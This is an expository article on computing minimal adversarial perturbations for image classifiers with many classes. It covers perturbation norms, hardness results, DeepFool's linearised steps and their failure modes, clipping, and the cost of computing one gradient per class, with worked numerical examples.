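# Computing minimal adversarial perturbations for classifiers with many classes

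## The problem and where the number of classes enters

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that changes the classifier's decision. For example, altering an image's pixel values too slightly for a person to notice can make a network that had labelled the image "whale" label it "turtle". Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues both described such inputs in 2013. A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change that alters the decision. Its size measures how much disturbance the classifier tolerates at that input, and *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls this size the robustness of the classifier at that point.

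Trying random perturbations is a poor way to find a minimal adversarial one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. The search therefore has to be deliberate, and researchers call any method for doing this an attack, whether or not anyone intends harm.

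A classifier with $K$ classes takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and computes $K$ scores, or logits, $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$. Its decision is the class with the highest score. Most networks convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which preserves their order and so doesn't change the decision. Let $c$ be the class that the classifier should keep predicting. Every other class is a rival, and the rival with the highest score at the original input is the runner-up. The gap to rival $k$ is $f_c(x)-f_k(x)$, which is positive when $c$ scores higher than $k$. The decision boundary around $x$ consists of the points where $c$ ties with whichever rival scores highest there.

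### Measuring the size of a change

"Smallest" needs a measure, and four are in common use. Each takes the perturbation $\delta$, the list of changes to the $d$ input values, and returns one number:

- $\ell_0$ counts the values that change at all, so a small $\ell_0$ size allows a few pixels to change as much as they like.
- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes, so it limits the total amount of change, wherever in the image it falls.
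- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, which can remain small when many pixels change a little.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change, so every pixel may move by up to that amount.

Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are not comparable. For example, shifting every value in a 32 × 32 colour image ($d=3{,}072$) by 8/255, a common $\ell_\infty$ limit for such images, gives a perturbation with a size of about 0.031 in $\ell_\infty$, 1.74 in $\ell_2$ and 96 in $\ell_1$, and exactly 3,072 in $\ell_0$, which is not strictly a norm but is commonly treated as one. Sizes also depend on the scale of the pixel values and on what $\ell_0$ counts. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a scale from 0 to 1, so changing one greyscale pixel from black to white has a size of 1.0 in both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. It counts a colour pixel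 once in $\ell_0$ even if all three of its colour values change, which gives the example above an $\ell_0$ size of 1,024.

None of these norms matches human perception. Carlini and colleagues say that considering only these norms is highly limited, but add that a classifier that fails against small perturbations in them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

With a norm in hand the problem takes the form in which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, write it:

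$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{k\neq c} f_k(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta),\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d .$$

The first condition requires some rival class to score at least as high as $c$. Ties count because, if the rival had to score strictly higher, there would be no smallest perturbation, only a sequence of ever smaller ones approaching the boundary. The second condition keeps every pixel within its valid range, which can increase the minimum distance but never reduce it, because it removes candidates. If the classifier already gets the input wrong, the answer is $\delta=0$.

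### One problem per rival class

The maximum in the first condition hides the classes. It reaches $f_c$ exactly when at least one rival does, so the successful perturbations form a union of $K-1$ sets, one for each rival. The smallest member of a union is the smallest among the smallest members of its parts:

$$d_k=\min\{\|\delta\|_p : f_k(x+\delta)\ge f_c(x+\delta),\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d\},\qquad \|\delta^\star\|_p=\min_{k\neq c} d_k .$$

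Here $\delta^\star$ is the minimal perturbation, and $d_k$ is infinite if the score of rival $k$ cannot reach that of $c$ anywhere in the valid range. The problem for rival $k$ involves only the difference between the scores of $c$ and $k$. At its solution, a third class may score higher than both, but the solution still counts because the decision has changed.

To see how the minimum behaves, suppose the input is a single pixel of brightness 0.5, the current class scores 3 at every brightness, and the scores of the other classes are linear in brightness.

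| Rival | Score at 0.5 | Change in score per unit of brightness | Distance to the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | −10 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | +20 | 0.15 |
| D | 2.5 | +0.5 | out of range |

With A and B as the only rival classes, the minimal perturbation is 0.2, and it changes the prediction to B even though A is the runner-up. Adding C lowers the minimum to 0.15. Adding D leaves it at 0.15 because D, although it becomes the runner-up, would match the predicted class's score only at a brightness of 1.5, and the pixel's maximum is 1.

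In general, a new class adds one more term to the minimum and leaves the others unchanged, so the distance to the nearest boundary can only shrink or stay the same. This assumes that the existing scores don't change. Retraining a network on more classes changes all its scores, so the argument doesn't prove that thousand-class networks are more fragile than ten-class ones.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the geometry for linear scores. Each rival contributes a flat boundary, so the region where $c$ wins is a polyhedron with at most $K-1$ faces, not counting those from the limits of the valid range. The input lies inside this region, and the shortest way out is through the nearest face. For a neural network, the faces bend and the region need not be a polyhedron, but every way out still passes through a tie between $c$ and some rival.

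One can also handle all the rival classes in a single search. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, do this by pushing the smallest of all the gaps, $f_c-\max_{k\neq c}f_k$, below zero. The rival that determines this gap may change during the search. The alternative is to run a separate search towards each rival, called a targeted run, and keep the closest result. Carlini and Wagner regard the single search as more efficient but often less accurate than separate searches. When the aim is the minimal perturbation, any misclassification found during a targeted run counts, even if it is not into the targeted class.

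### Passes, gradients and the Jacobian

A network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A forward pass runs an input through the whole chain. One forward pass gives all $K$ scores, because the last layer computes them together.

An attack needs gradients to determine which way to move the input. The gradient of a score is a list of $d$ numbers, one per input value, each giving the rate at which the score changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Software computes it in a backward pass, which starts from a single number at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the input. That number can be a score, a gap or any other quantity computed from the scores. One backward pass therefore gives all $d$ entries of the gradient, but for only one score or gap.

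The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, with $K$ rows and $d$ columns. Row $k$ is the gradient of $f_k$, and subtracting row $k$ from row $c$ gives the gradient of $f_c - f_k$. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, the table has about 150 million entries. Comparing all the rivals' scores takes one forward pass, but comparing all their gradients directly takes one backward pass per class, which is a lot of computation when $K$ is large.

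Passes are therefore the natural unit for measuring computation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) counts each forward pass and each backward pass as one query. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes, so a budget of 1,000 queries may allow about twice as many passes under their definition.

### From one distance per input to a robustness curve

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The main alternative is a fixed-budget attack, which takes a size $\varepsilon$ set in advance and looks for any misclassified point within that distance. The best-known example, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss (the training measure of error) and pulls the point back whenever it is further than $\varepsilon$ from the original. Fixed-budget attacks suit a definition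 of robustness as the worst loss within a given budget, while minimum-norm attacks suit one based on the average or median distance to the nearest misclassified point. Carlini and colleagues describe both definitions as common.

Distances carry more information. Suppose five test images have minimal distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, where 0 means that the classifier was wrong to begin with. Then accuracy is 80% without any perturbation, 60% once perturbations of size 0.2 are allowed, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 0.9 and zero at 1.4. In general the robustness curve is

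$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds }\varepsilon ,$$

and one minimum-norm run per input is enough to draw all of it. A fixed-budget attack gives a single point, and Croce and Hein note that PGD has to start again for every new threshold.

A fixed-budget attack can also be used to find a distance by searching over the budget $\varepsilon$. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, doubles $\varepsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success. It allows ten search steps within a total of 2,000 queries, or about 200 per step. Someone who cares about only one particular budget doesn't need this search, because they can run a fixed-budget attack at that budget directly.

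But comparing classifiers at a single budget can be misleading, because robustness curves cross. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget from its usual reference value and measured how the rankings produced by AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, changed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 17 defended models moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, all ten models moved by at least two places under $\ell_\infty$.

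### Why attacks return upper bounds

For linear scores, a formula gives the minimal perturbation, but Croce and Hein describe the problem as "non-convex and NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers". Non-convex means that a search can stop at a point on the boundary that no small move improves, even though another boundary point is closer to the input. NP-hard means that a fast exact method for this problem would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast exact method.

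*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) has the result closest to this problem. It shows that for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, deciding whether any misclassified input lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is NP-complete. The proof encodes a logical formula as a network, so that finding an adversarial example amounts to finding an assignment that makes the formula true. Computing the minimal distance is at least as hard, because comparing it with $\varepsilon$ answers the decision question.

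Computing a minimal adversarial perturbation can be hard even with one rival class, and more classes multiply the number of such problems. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that Croce and Hein cite. It also showed that a related problem, deciding whether any permitted input leads to a permitted output, is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. This hardness can apply to a single rival because the gap between its score and the original class's score is a single output.

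Exact computation remains slow even when the input dimension $d$ is small. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of the input space, so one could in principle examine the regions one by one. With $L$ layers and at most $n$ units in each hidden layer, this takes time that grows roughly as $n^{(L-1)d}$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no general method does essentially better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about logical formulas, holds. Approximating the answer with a guarantee is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows for $\ell_1$ that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about $\ln N$, where $N$ is the total number of units.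 For 10,000 units, this factor is about 9.

All of these are worst-case results, proved using networks constructed to be difficult. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that the difficulty can persist when a little noise is added to the weights, but explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. On small trained networks, where exact solvers still finish, Marro and Lombardi found that the best of seven attacks overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

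If an attack returns a valid input and a forward pass confirms that the classifier gets it wrong, the distance to that input is an upper bound on the minimal distance. Croce and Hein report that attacks sometimes overestimate the minimal distance drastically. Overestimating it makes the classifier look more robust than it is, so a robustness curve drawn from attacks lies on or above the true one. Taking the smallest distance that several attacks find for each input keeps the bound valid and can only tighten it.

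The same reasoning applies to a method that ignores some rival classes. It takes the minimum over a shorter list, so its answer may be too large, but the bound still holds. To save time on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner ran their attack against only 100 randomly chosen target classes instead of all the incorrect ones. Such a sample includes the nearest rival about one time in ten.

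## Finding the nearest class boundary by linearisation

When the scores are linear in the input, an exact formula gives the distance to the boundary with each of the $K-1$ other classes, and the smallest distance identifies the nearest boundary. DeepFool, the 2015 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, extends this to neural networks. It treats the scores as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary under that approximation, and repeats from the new point.

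### One rival with a flat boundary

Take a single rival $k$ and write $g_k(x)=f_c(x)-f_k(x)$ for the gap. If both scores are linear, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap by $w_k\cdot\delta$, where $w_k=\nabla g_k$ is the gradient of the gap and is the same everywhere. The rival therefore draws level when

$$w_k\cdot\delta=-g_k(x).$$

Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and the task is to find the shortest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product $w_k\cdot\delta$ is never larger in absolute value than $\|w_k\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, so $\|\delta\|_2$ must be at least $g_k(x)/\|w_k\|_2$. A perturbation achieves this minimum only if it points exactly against the gradient:

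$$\delta=-\frac{g_k(x)}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\,w_k .$$

This moves $x$ perpendicularly onto the hyperplane, the flat surface on which the two classes tie.

The distance is thus the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the fastest rate at which changing the input can close it. The gap alone is a poor guide to distance because it doesn't account for this rate. It also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten makes every gap ten times larger but leaves the distances unchanged, because the gradients grow by the same factor.

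For the other norms, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz. It bounds $w_k\cdot\delta$ by $\|w_k\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and the distance becomes

$$\frac{g_k(x)}{\|w_k\|_q}.$$

The norm $\ell_q$ is the dual of $\ell_p$. The formula is older than adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997) used it in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* to find the plane that best separates two sets of points. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004) restated it in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* and noted that others had derived it earlier in different settings.

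| Norm that measures the perturbation | Norm of the gradient in the formula | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$, the largest absolute entry | Changes only the input value with the largest gradient entry |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | Changes each value in proportion to its gradient entry |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute entries | Changes every value by the same amount, each against the sign of its gradient entry |

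For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general step, which changes input value $j$ by $-g_k(x)\,|w_{k,j}|^{q-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{k,j})/\|w_k\|_q^q$. Setting $q=2$ recovers the $\ell_2$ formula.

### Several rivals and the three-rival example

With $K$ classes and linear scores, the method computes this distance for every rival class and moves the input to the nearest point on the closest hyperplane. This point is always on the boundary of the region where $c$ has the highest score, because if the straight path to it crossed another rival's hyperplane first, that hyperplane would be closer and the method would have used it instead.

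*Polyhedral Boundary Projection* (Mangasarian, 1997) treats this problem for an arbitrary norm and reduces it to finding "the minimum of m easily evaluated numbers", where $m$ is the number of half-spaces whose intersection forms the polyhedron. (Elsewhere in this reference, $m$ is the number of features entering the last layer.) A linear classifier describes the polyhedron in this form, with one half-space per rival class. If the polyhedron were known only as the convex combinations of a set of points, the same projection would be a much harder, non-convex problem.

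The following example has two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with no limits on their range, and starts at the origin. The current class scores 0 everywhere, and the three rivals score

$$f_A=-1+x_1,\qquad f_B=-2+4x_2,\qquad f_C=-3.4+3x_1+4x_2 .$$

| Rival | Gap at the origin | $\ell_1$ distance | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
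| C | 3.4 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.486 |

The three distances for C, for example, differ because each is 3.4 divided by a different norm of the gradient of C's gap. That gradient is $(-3,-4)$, which has a largest absolute entry of 4, a Euclidean length of 5 and an absolute sum of 7.

A is the runner-up, but it is the furthest of the three in every norm. Under $\ell_2$, B is nearest, with minimal perturbation $(0,\,0.5)$. Under $\ell_\infty$, C is nearest, with minimal perturbation $(0.486,\,0.486)$, because changing either input value can reduce the gap to C, and changing both by the same amount has the same $\ell_\infty$ norm as changing only one. Sorting the rivals by gap therefore gives the reverse of their order by $\ell_\infty$ distance.

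The $\ell_2$ step towards C also shows why misclassification into a class other than the target counts. The step ends at $(0.408,\,0.544)$, where C ties with the current class but B scores higher, at 0.176, so the classifier predicts B.

### DeepFool step by step

Because a network's gradients change from point to point, $g_k(x)/\|\nabla g_k(x)\|_q$ is now the linearised distance to rival $k$ rather than the exact one. It is what the distance would be if the scores kept changing at their current rates. DeepFool recomputes it after every move. Its $\ell_2$ version runs as follows.

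1. Set $x_0$ to the original input and record its class $c$.
2. Run the network at the current point $x_i$. If the decision is no longer $c$, go to step 6.
3. For every rival $k$, compute the gap $g_k(x_i)$ and its gradient $\nabla g_k(x_i)$.
4. Choose the rival $l$ with the smallest linearised distance, $g_k(x_i)/\|\nabla g_k(x_i)\|_2$.
5. Move to $x_{i+1}=x_i-\dfrac{g_l(x_i)}{\|\nabla g_l(x_i)\|_2^2}\nabla g_l(x_i)$ and return to step 2.
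6. Add up all the moves to get the total perturbation.

For another norm, steps 4 and 5 use the corresponding distance and perturbation from the formulas above. Step 4 compares all the rivals again each round, so the chosen rival can change.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then multiply the total perturbation by $1+\eta$, with $\eta=0.02$, because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it. In the three-rival example, the first step lands exactly on B's boundary, where the gap is zero and any further step would have zero length. Multiplying by 1.02 gives $(0,\,0.51)$, where B leads by 0.04. The resulting perturbation is 2% larger than the minimum.

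When the gap is curved, the steps can also stop short of the boundary. Suppose there is a single input value $t$, starting at 0, and one rival with gap $3-4t+t^2$, which first reaches zero at $t=1$. Repeated linearisation gives the points 0.75, 0.975 and 0.9997. None of them crosses the boundary, but multiplying the third by 1.02 gives 1.0197, which does.

Those steps are Newton's method, the standard way of finding where a function equals zero by following its tangent. With more than one input value, the tangent reaches zero on a hyperplane instead of at a single point, and DeepFool goes to the closest point on that hyperplane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the two-class version as the normal flow method, an existing form of Newton's method for equations with more unknowns than constraints. They also describe it as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size, so the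 basic algorithm has no learning rate to tune.

Like Newton's method, DeepFool can fail, but *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) proves that it converges for two classes under certain conditions. Suppose some boundary point lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input, and that throughout this neighbourhood the gradient has length at least $\zeta$ and changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If $\varepsilon<(\zeta/\beta)^2$, DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary.

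This condition compares a length with a squared length, so whether it holds depends on the scale of the pixel values. It is safer to conclude only that the steps converge when the boundary is close and the gradient neither vanishes nor changes quickly. ReLU networks don't strictly satisfy the assumptions, because their gradients jump between linear regions. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, DeepFool changed the decision on 99.1% of images for a normally trained ImageNet network, but on only 93.4% for a network trained to be robust on MNIST's handwritten digits.

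### Why the chosen rival may be wrong

DeepFool can reach a class boundary that isn't the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the algorithm as greedy, meaning that it takes the best-looking step each time without reconsidering earlier ones, and state that it may miss the minimal perturbation. In *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) also note that its stopping rule ensures misclassification but doesn't guarantee that the perturbation is minimal.

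Changing B's score in the three-rival example to $-2+4x_2-2x_2^2$ shows how this happens. The new score has the same value and gradient at the origin as the old one, but it levels off and reaches its maximum of 0 at $x_2=1$. The true $\ell_2$ distance to B is therefore 1, and C is the nearest rival, at 0.68.

| Current point | Linearised distance to A | To B | To C | Step towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
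| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | B |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | B |
| (0, 0.75) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.08 | C |

The third step reaches C's boundary at $(0.048,\,0.814)$, which is 0.815 from the origin, or 20% further than necessary. DeepFool reaches the right rival only after two steps towards the wrong one, and it never restarts from the origin to find a shorter route. Even when DeepFool picks the right rival from the start, the perturbation can be too large, because a step can land well beyond the boundary or approach it at an angle.

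Brau and colleagues propose the Closest Boundary strategy, which uses linearisation only to choose directions. It computes the gradient of every gap once, at the original input. For each rival, it then follows a straight line against that gradient and uses a root-finding routine, such as bisection, to find where the scores first tie. It returns the shortest of these lines. In the modified example, this gives the correct 0.68, because the line towards B runs all the way to 1 before the scores tie. The gap can cross zero several times along a line, so the routine has to look for the first crossing. The strategy also relies on each line pointing towards the nearest part of its boundary, which is most plausible when the input is already close to that boundary.

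Other researchers use the linearised distance without taking any steps. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) adds a training penalty for every example whose linearised distance falls below a chosen margin. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses the same approximation to predict how much worse a network will perform on new data than on its training data. Both papers apply the approximation to hidden-layer activations as well as the input.

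On its own, the linearised distance is only an estimate of robustness. In the one-dimensional example above, it is 0.75 when the true distance is 1, so reporting it as an upper bound would be wrong.

### Linearise the scores, not the probabilities

The softmax doesn't move the boundary, but it changes the gradients and therefore the linearised distances. In the original three-rival example, the scores are exactly linear and the $\ell_2$ distances are 1, 0.5 and 0.68. Linearising the softmax probabilities instead gives about 1.01, 0.90 and 1.41. DeepFool would then take a single step of length 0.90, which changes the decision, and stop with a perturbation 80% larger than the minimum, even before the overshoot. The effect is worse for a confident network, because its probabilities barely change when the input changes slightly.

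Published descriptions of DeepFool differ on what it linearises. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as linearising the class probabilities. They used it to track the average distance from images to the boundary during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When DeepFool failed, they added random noise to the image and retried until it succeeded. They found that the distance generally shrank after the first round of training. If they did linearise probabilities, their distances are probably too large. That would not easily explain the shrinking trend, because networks usually become more confident as they train, which would increase the overestimate.

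### Staying within the valid range

The formulas above don't restrict input values, but pixel values must stay within a fixed range. The usual remedy is to clip any value outside the range to the nearest limit. Clipping rarely matters much under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, because the perturbation spreads over many pixels and changes each only slightly.

Clipping the perturbed image to the valid pixel range matters a great deal under $\ell_1$. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard ran the $\ell_1$ version of DeepFool against VGG-16, an ImageNet network. It changed the decision on almost 100% of images while altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping reduced the success rate to 13%. Each $\ell_1$ step puts the entire change into one input value, so clipping that value removes most of the perturbation. Clipping after every step rather than at the end didn't help.

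The three-rival example shows the same problem. Suppose $x_2$ cannot exceed 0.45. Clipping shortens the $\ell_1$ step towards B from $(0,\,0.5)$ to $(0,\,0.45)$, where B still trails by 0.2. Since $x_1$ has no effect on B, B is now out of reach. C can still tie at $(0.533,\,0.45)$, a step of $\ell_1$ size 0.983, just below the distance of 1 to A. The limit has therefore changed the nearest rival from B to C, and clipping the step towards B would not reveal this.

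*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) accounts for the allowed input range when computing the distance to each class boundary. It linearises the scores, finds the smallest perturbation for each rival class that keeps the input within range, and takes the smallest of these. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact minimum. Croce and Hein also include the range in their attack's projections.

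To find $\ell_1$ perturbations, SparseFool first runs $\ell_2$ DeepFool to find a point near the boundary, and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes one input value at a time, starting with the one that has the largest gradient entry, and moves on to the next only when a value reaches its limit. Because the boundary is flat only locally, the algorithm repeats this procedure until the decision changes.

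### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested $\ell_2$ DeepFool on six networks and reported the average perturbation size relative to the image, $\|\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$. They compared it with two earlier methods. The fast gradient sign method takes one step that changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction increases the loss. The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues solves a series of optimisation problems that trade off the size of the perturbation against its success. Each cell below gives the relative size and the time per image.

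| Network and data | Classes | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 10 | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10 | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
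| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | not reported |

DeepFool needed fewer than three iterations to change the decision. On GoogLeNet, the average relative perturbation was $1.9\times10^{-3}$. DeepFool took 800 ms per image, compared with 80 ms for the fast gradient sign method. The ImageNet times were measured on a graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop, so only times within a row are comparable.

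The comparison with the fast gradient sign method favours DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel equally, which suits $\ell_\infty$ but is wasteful under $\ell_2$, and it used a single step size for all images, large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison under $\ell_\infty$ on the four ten-class networks, DeepFool's perturbations were about two to three times smaller, compared with three and a half to five times under $\ell_2$. The penalty method is the fairer benchmark for accuracy. DeepFool's perturbations were between 4% and 23% smaller than the penalty method's and took a small fraction of the time to compute.

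DeepFool took four to six times as long as the fast gradient sign method with ten classes, and about ten times as long with a thousand. The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, so computing a separate gradient for all 1,000 classes at every step should have taken DeepFool far longer. The ImageNet runs probably compared only a few rival classes per step, an option that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists among DeepFool's parameters.

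Another experiment shows why the accuracy of the distance matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues continued training the Network in Network model on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and measured its robustness during training with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method gave a larger apparent gain in robustness than DeepFool, and did not reveal a loss of robustness after the first round of extra training.

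Later work showed that DeepFool overestimates the minimal distance to a class boundary. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.31 for DeepFool. The attacks of Croce and Hein and of Pintor and colleagues both reached 0.10, and SuperDeepFool, which adds a corrective projection to DeepFool's steps, reached 0.09.

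## The cost of one gradient per class, and ways to avoid it

A full DeepFool step takes one forward pass and $K-1$ backward passes, because each rival class's gap requires its own backward pass. Three steps take 27 backward passes with ten classes and about 3,000 with a thousand.

| Classes | Backward passes per step | Backward passes in three steps | Memory for one stored Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
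| 10 | 9 | 27 | 6 MB |
| 1,000 | 999 | 2,997 | 602 MB |
| 21,841 | 21,840 | 65,520 | 13 GB |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 299,997 | 60 GB |

The memory figures are for a single 224 × 224-pixel colour image, with each derivative stored as a 32-bit number. The image has 150,528 input values, so each class adds a row of 0.6 MB. The third line is for the full ImageNet collection, often called ImageNet-21k.

If a backward pass takes 10 milliseconds, three steps take about 0.3 seconds per image with ten classes, 30 seconds with a thousand, and 50 minutes with 100,000. A robustness curve drawn from 10,000 test images would take 45 minutes with ten classes and three and a half days with a thousand.

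The computation needed for one gradient per class deterred researchers early on. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) compared perturbations computed from the derivatives of all the network's outputs with those computed from the loss alone. Using all the outputs was "K times more expensive" and not much more effective, so training used only the loss-based perturbations. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) wanted to penalise large Jacobians during training, but judged that one backward pass per class would take too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

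### Looping over the classes or batching them

The simplest implementation loops over the rivals. It runs the network forward once, keeps the intermediate values, and then runs one backward pass per rival. After each pass, it computes the linearised distance and keeps the gradient only if that rival is the nearest so far. It holds at most two gradients in memory, about 1.2 MB for the image above, regardless of the number of classes. But it still makes $K-1$ backward passes, one after another.

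Batching runs many backward passes in parallel. The amount of arithmetic is the same, but if a single pass leaves part of the graphics card idle, a batch can finish much sooner than the same passes run one at a time. Once the card is fully busy, larger batches don't save any more time.

Current software, such as PyTorch's *torch.func.jacrev*, offers both. This function computes Jacobians by backward passes, and its `chunk_size` setting controls how many rows it computes at a time. The default batches all of them, a value of 1 loops row by row, and values in between trade memory for speed. The choice shouldn't meaningfully affect the result. The documentation of a similar tool, solvax's *Memory-bounded Jacobians*, says that results agree to normal floating-point tolerance, though not bit for bit.

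Besides the finished Jacobian, a batch of backward passes must store each pass's gradients through the hidden layers, which can be larger than the input. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 values for a 224 × 224 image, so a batch of 1,000 backward passes needs 3.2 GB for the gradients at that layer alone, five times the size of the Jacobian. solvax describes its memory estimate as a heuristic because the storage depends on the whole program, not only on the final Jacobian.

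A sensible compromise is to compute perhaps 50 rows at a time, take their norms, and keep only the best gradient before starting the next 50. The rows then occupy 30 MB. Setting `chunk_size` to 50 isn't enough, because the function still returns the complete Jacobian.

A batched Jacobian takes more computation than one backward pass, but the two are easy to confuse because the Jacobian takes only one line of code. Croce and Hein, whose Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also compares all the rival classes at every iteration, write that the Jacobian can "in principle" come from a single backward pass, and they count each iteration as two forward passes and one backward pass. With one backward pass per rival instead, the total per iteration is 11 passes for ten classes and 1,001 for a thousand.

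Croce and Hein's timings suggest that the lower count leaves out some of the work. They gave PGD 1.5 times as many iterations as FAB so that the two attacks would have equal budgets. Yet on 1,000 MNIST images, FAB took 1,613 seconds, about twice as long as PGD's 765 seconds per threshold (3,825 for five thresholds). The ratio was similar on CIFAR-10. FAB's projections may account for some of the extra time, although Croce and Hein say the projections take much less computation than the passes except in shallow networks. They acknowledge that the Jacobian takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, and for such datasets they propose a version of FAB that considers one rival class at a time.

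### An exact shortcut through the last layer

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. The rest of the network turns the input into $m$ features $h(x)$, and the last layer computes the scores as $f(x)=Wh(x)+b$, where row $w_k$ of the matrix $W$ holds the weights for class $k$. All the nonlinearity is in $h$, which the classes share, so most of the backward passes are redundant when the number of classes $K$ is much larger than $m$.

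Let $J_h$ be the Jacobian of the features, a table with $m$ rows and $d$ columns. By the chain rule, the gradient of the gap to rival $k$ is

$$\nabla g_k=J_h^{\top}(w_c-w_k).$$

Its squared length is therefore

$$\|\nabla g_k\|_2^2=(w_c-w_k)^{\top}\,G\,(w_c-w_k),\qquad G=J_hJ_h^{\top}.$$

$G$ is the $m\times m$ matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of the gradients of features $i$ and $j$. It doesn't depend on the class, so once we have $G$, we can compute the $\ell_2$ norms of all the gap gradients without another pass through the network.

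Suppose there are two features, with gradients $(3,4)$ and $(0,1)$. Then $G$ has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and 4 in the other two entries. For a rival with weight difference $w_c-w_k=(1,-2)$, the formula gives $25-16+4=13$. Computing the gradient directly gives $(3,4)-2\,(0,1)=(3,2)$, whose squared length is also 13.

A DeepFool step then runs as follows:

1. Run the network forward, then run one backward pass for each of the $m$ features to obtain $J_h$.
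2. Multiply $J_h$ by its transpose to obtain $G$.
3. Compute every rival's gradient norm from $G$, divide the gaps by these norms, and choose the smallest distance.
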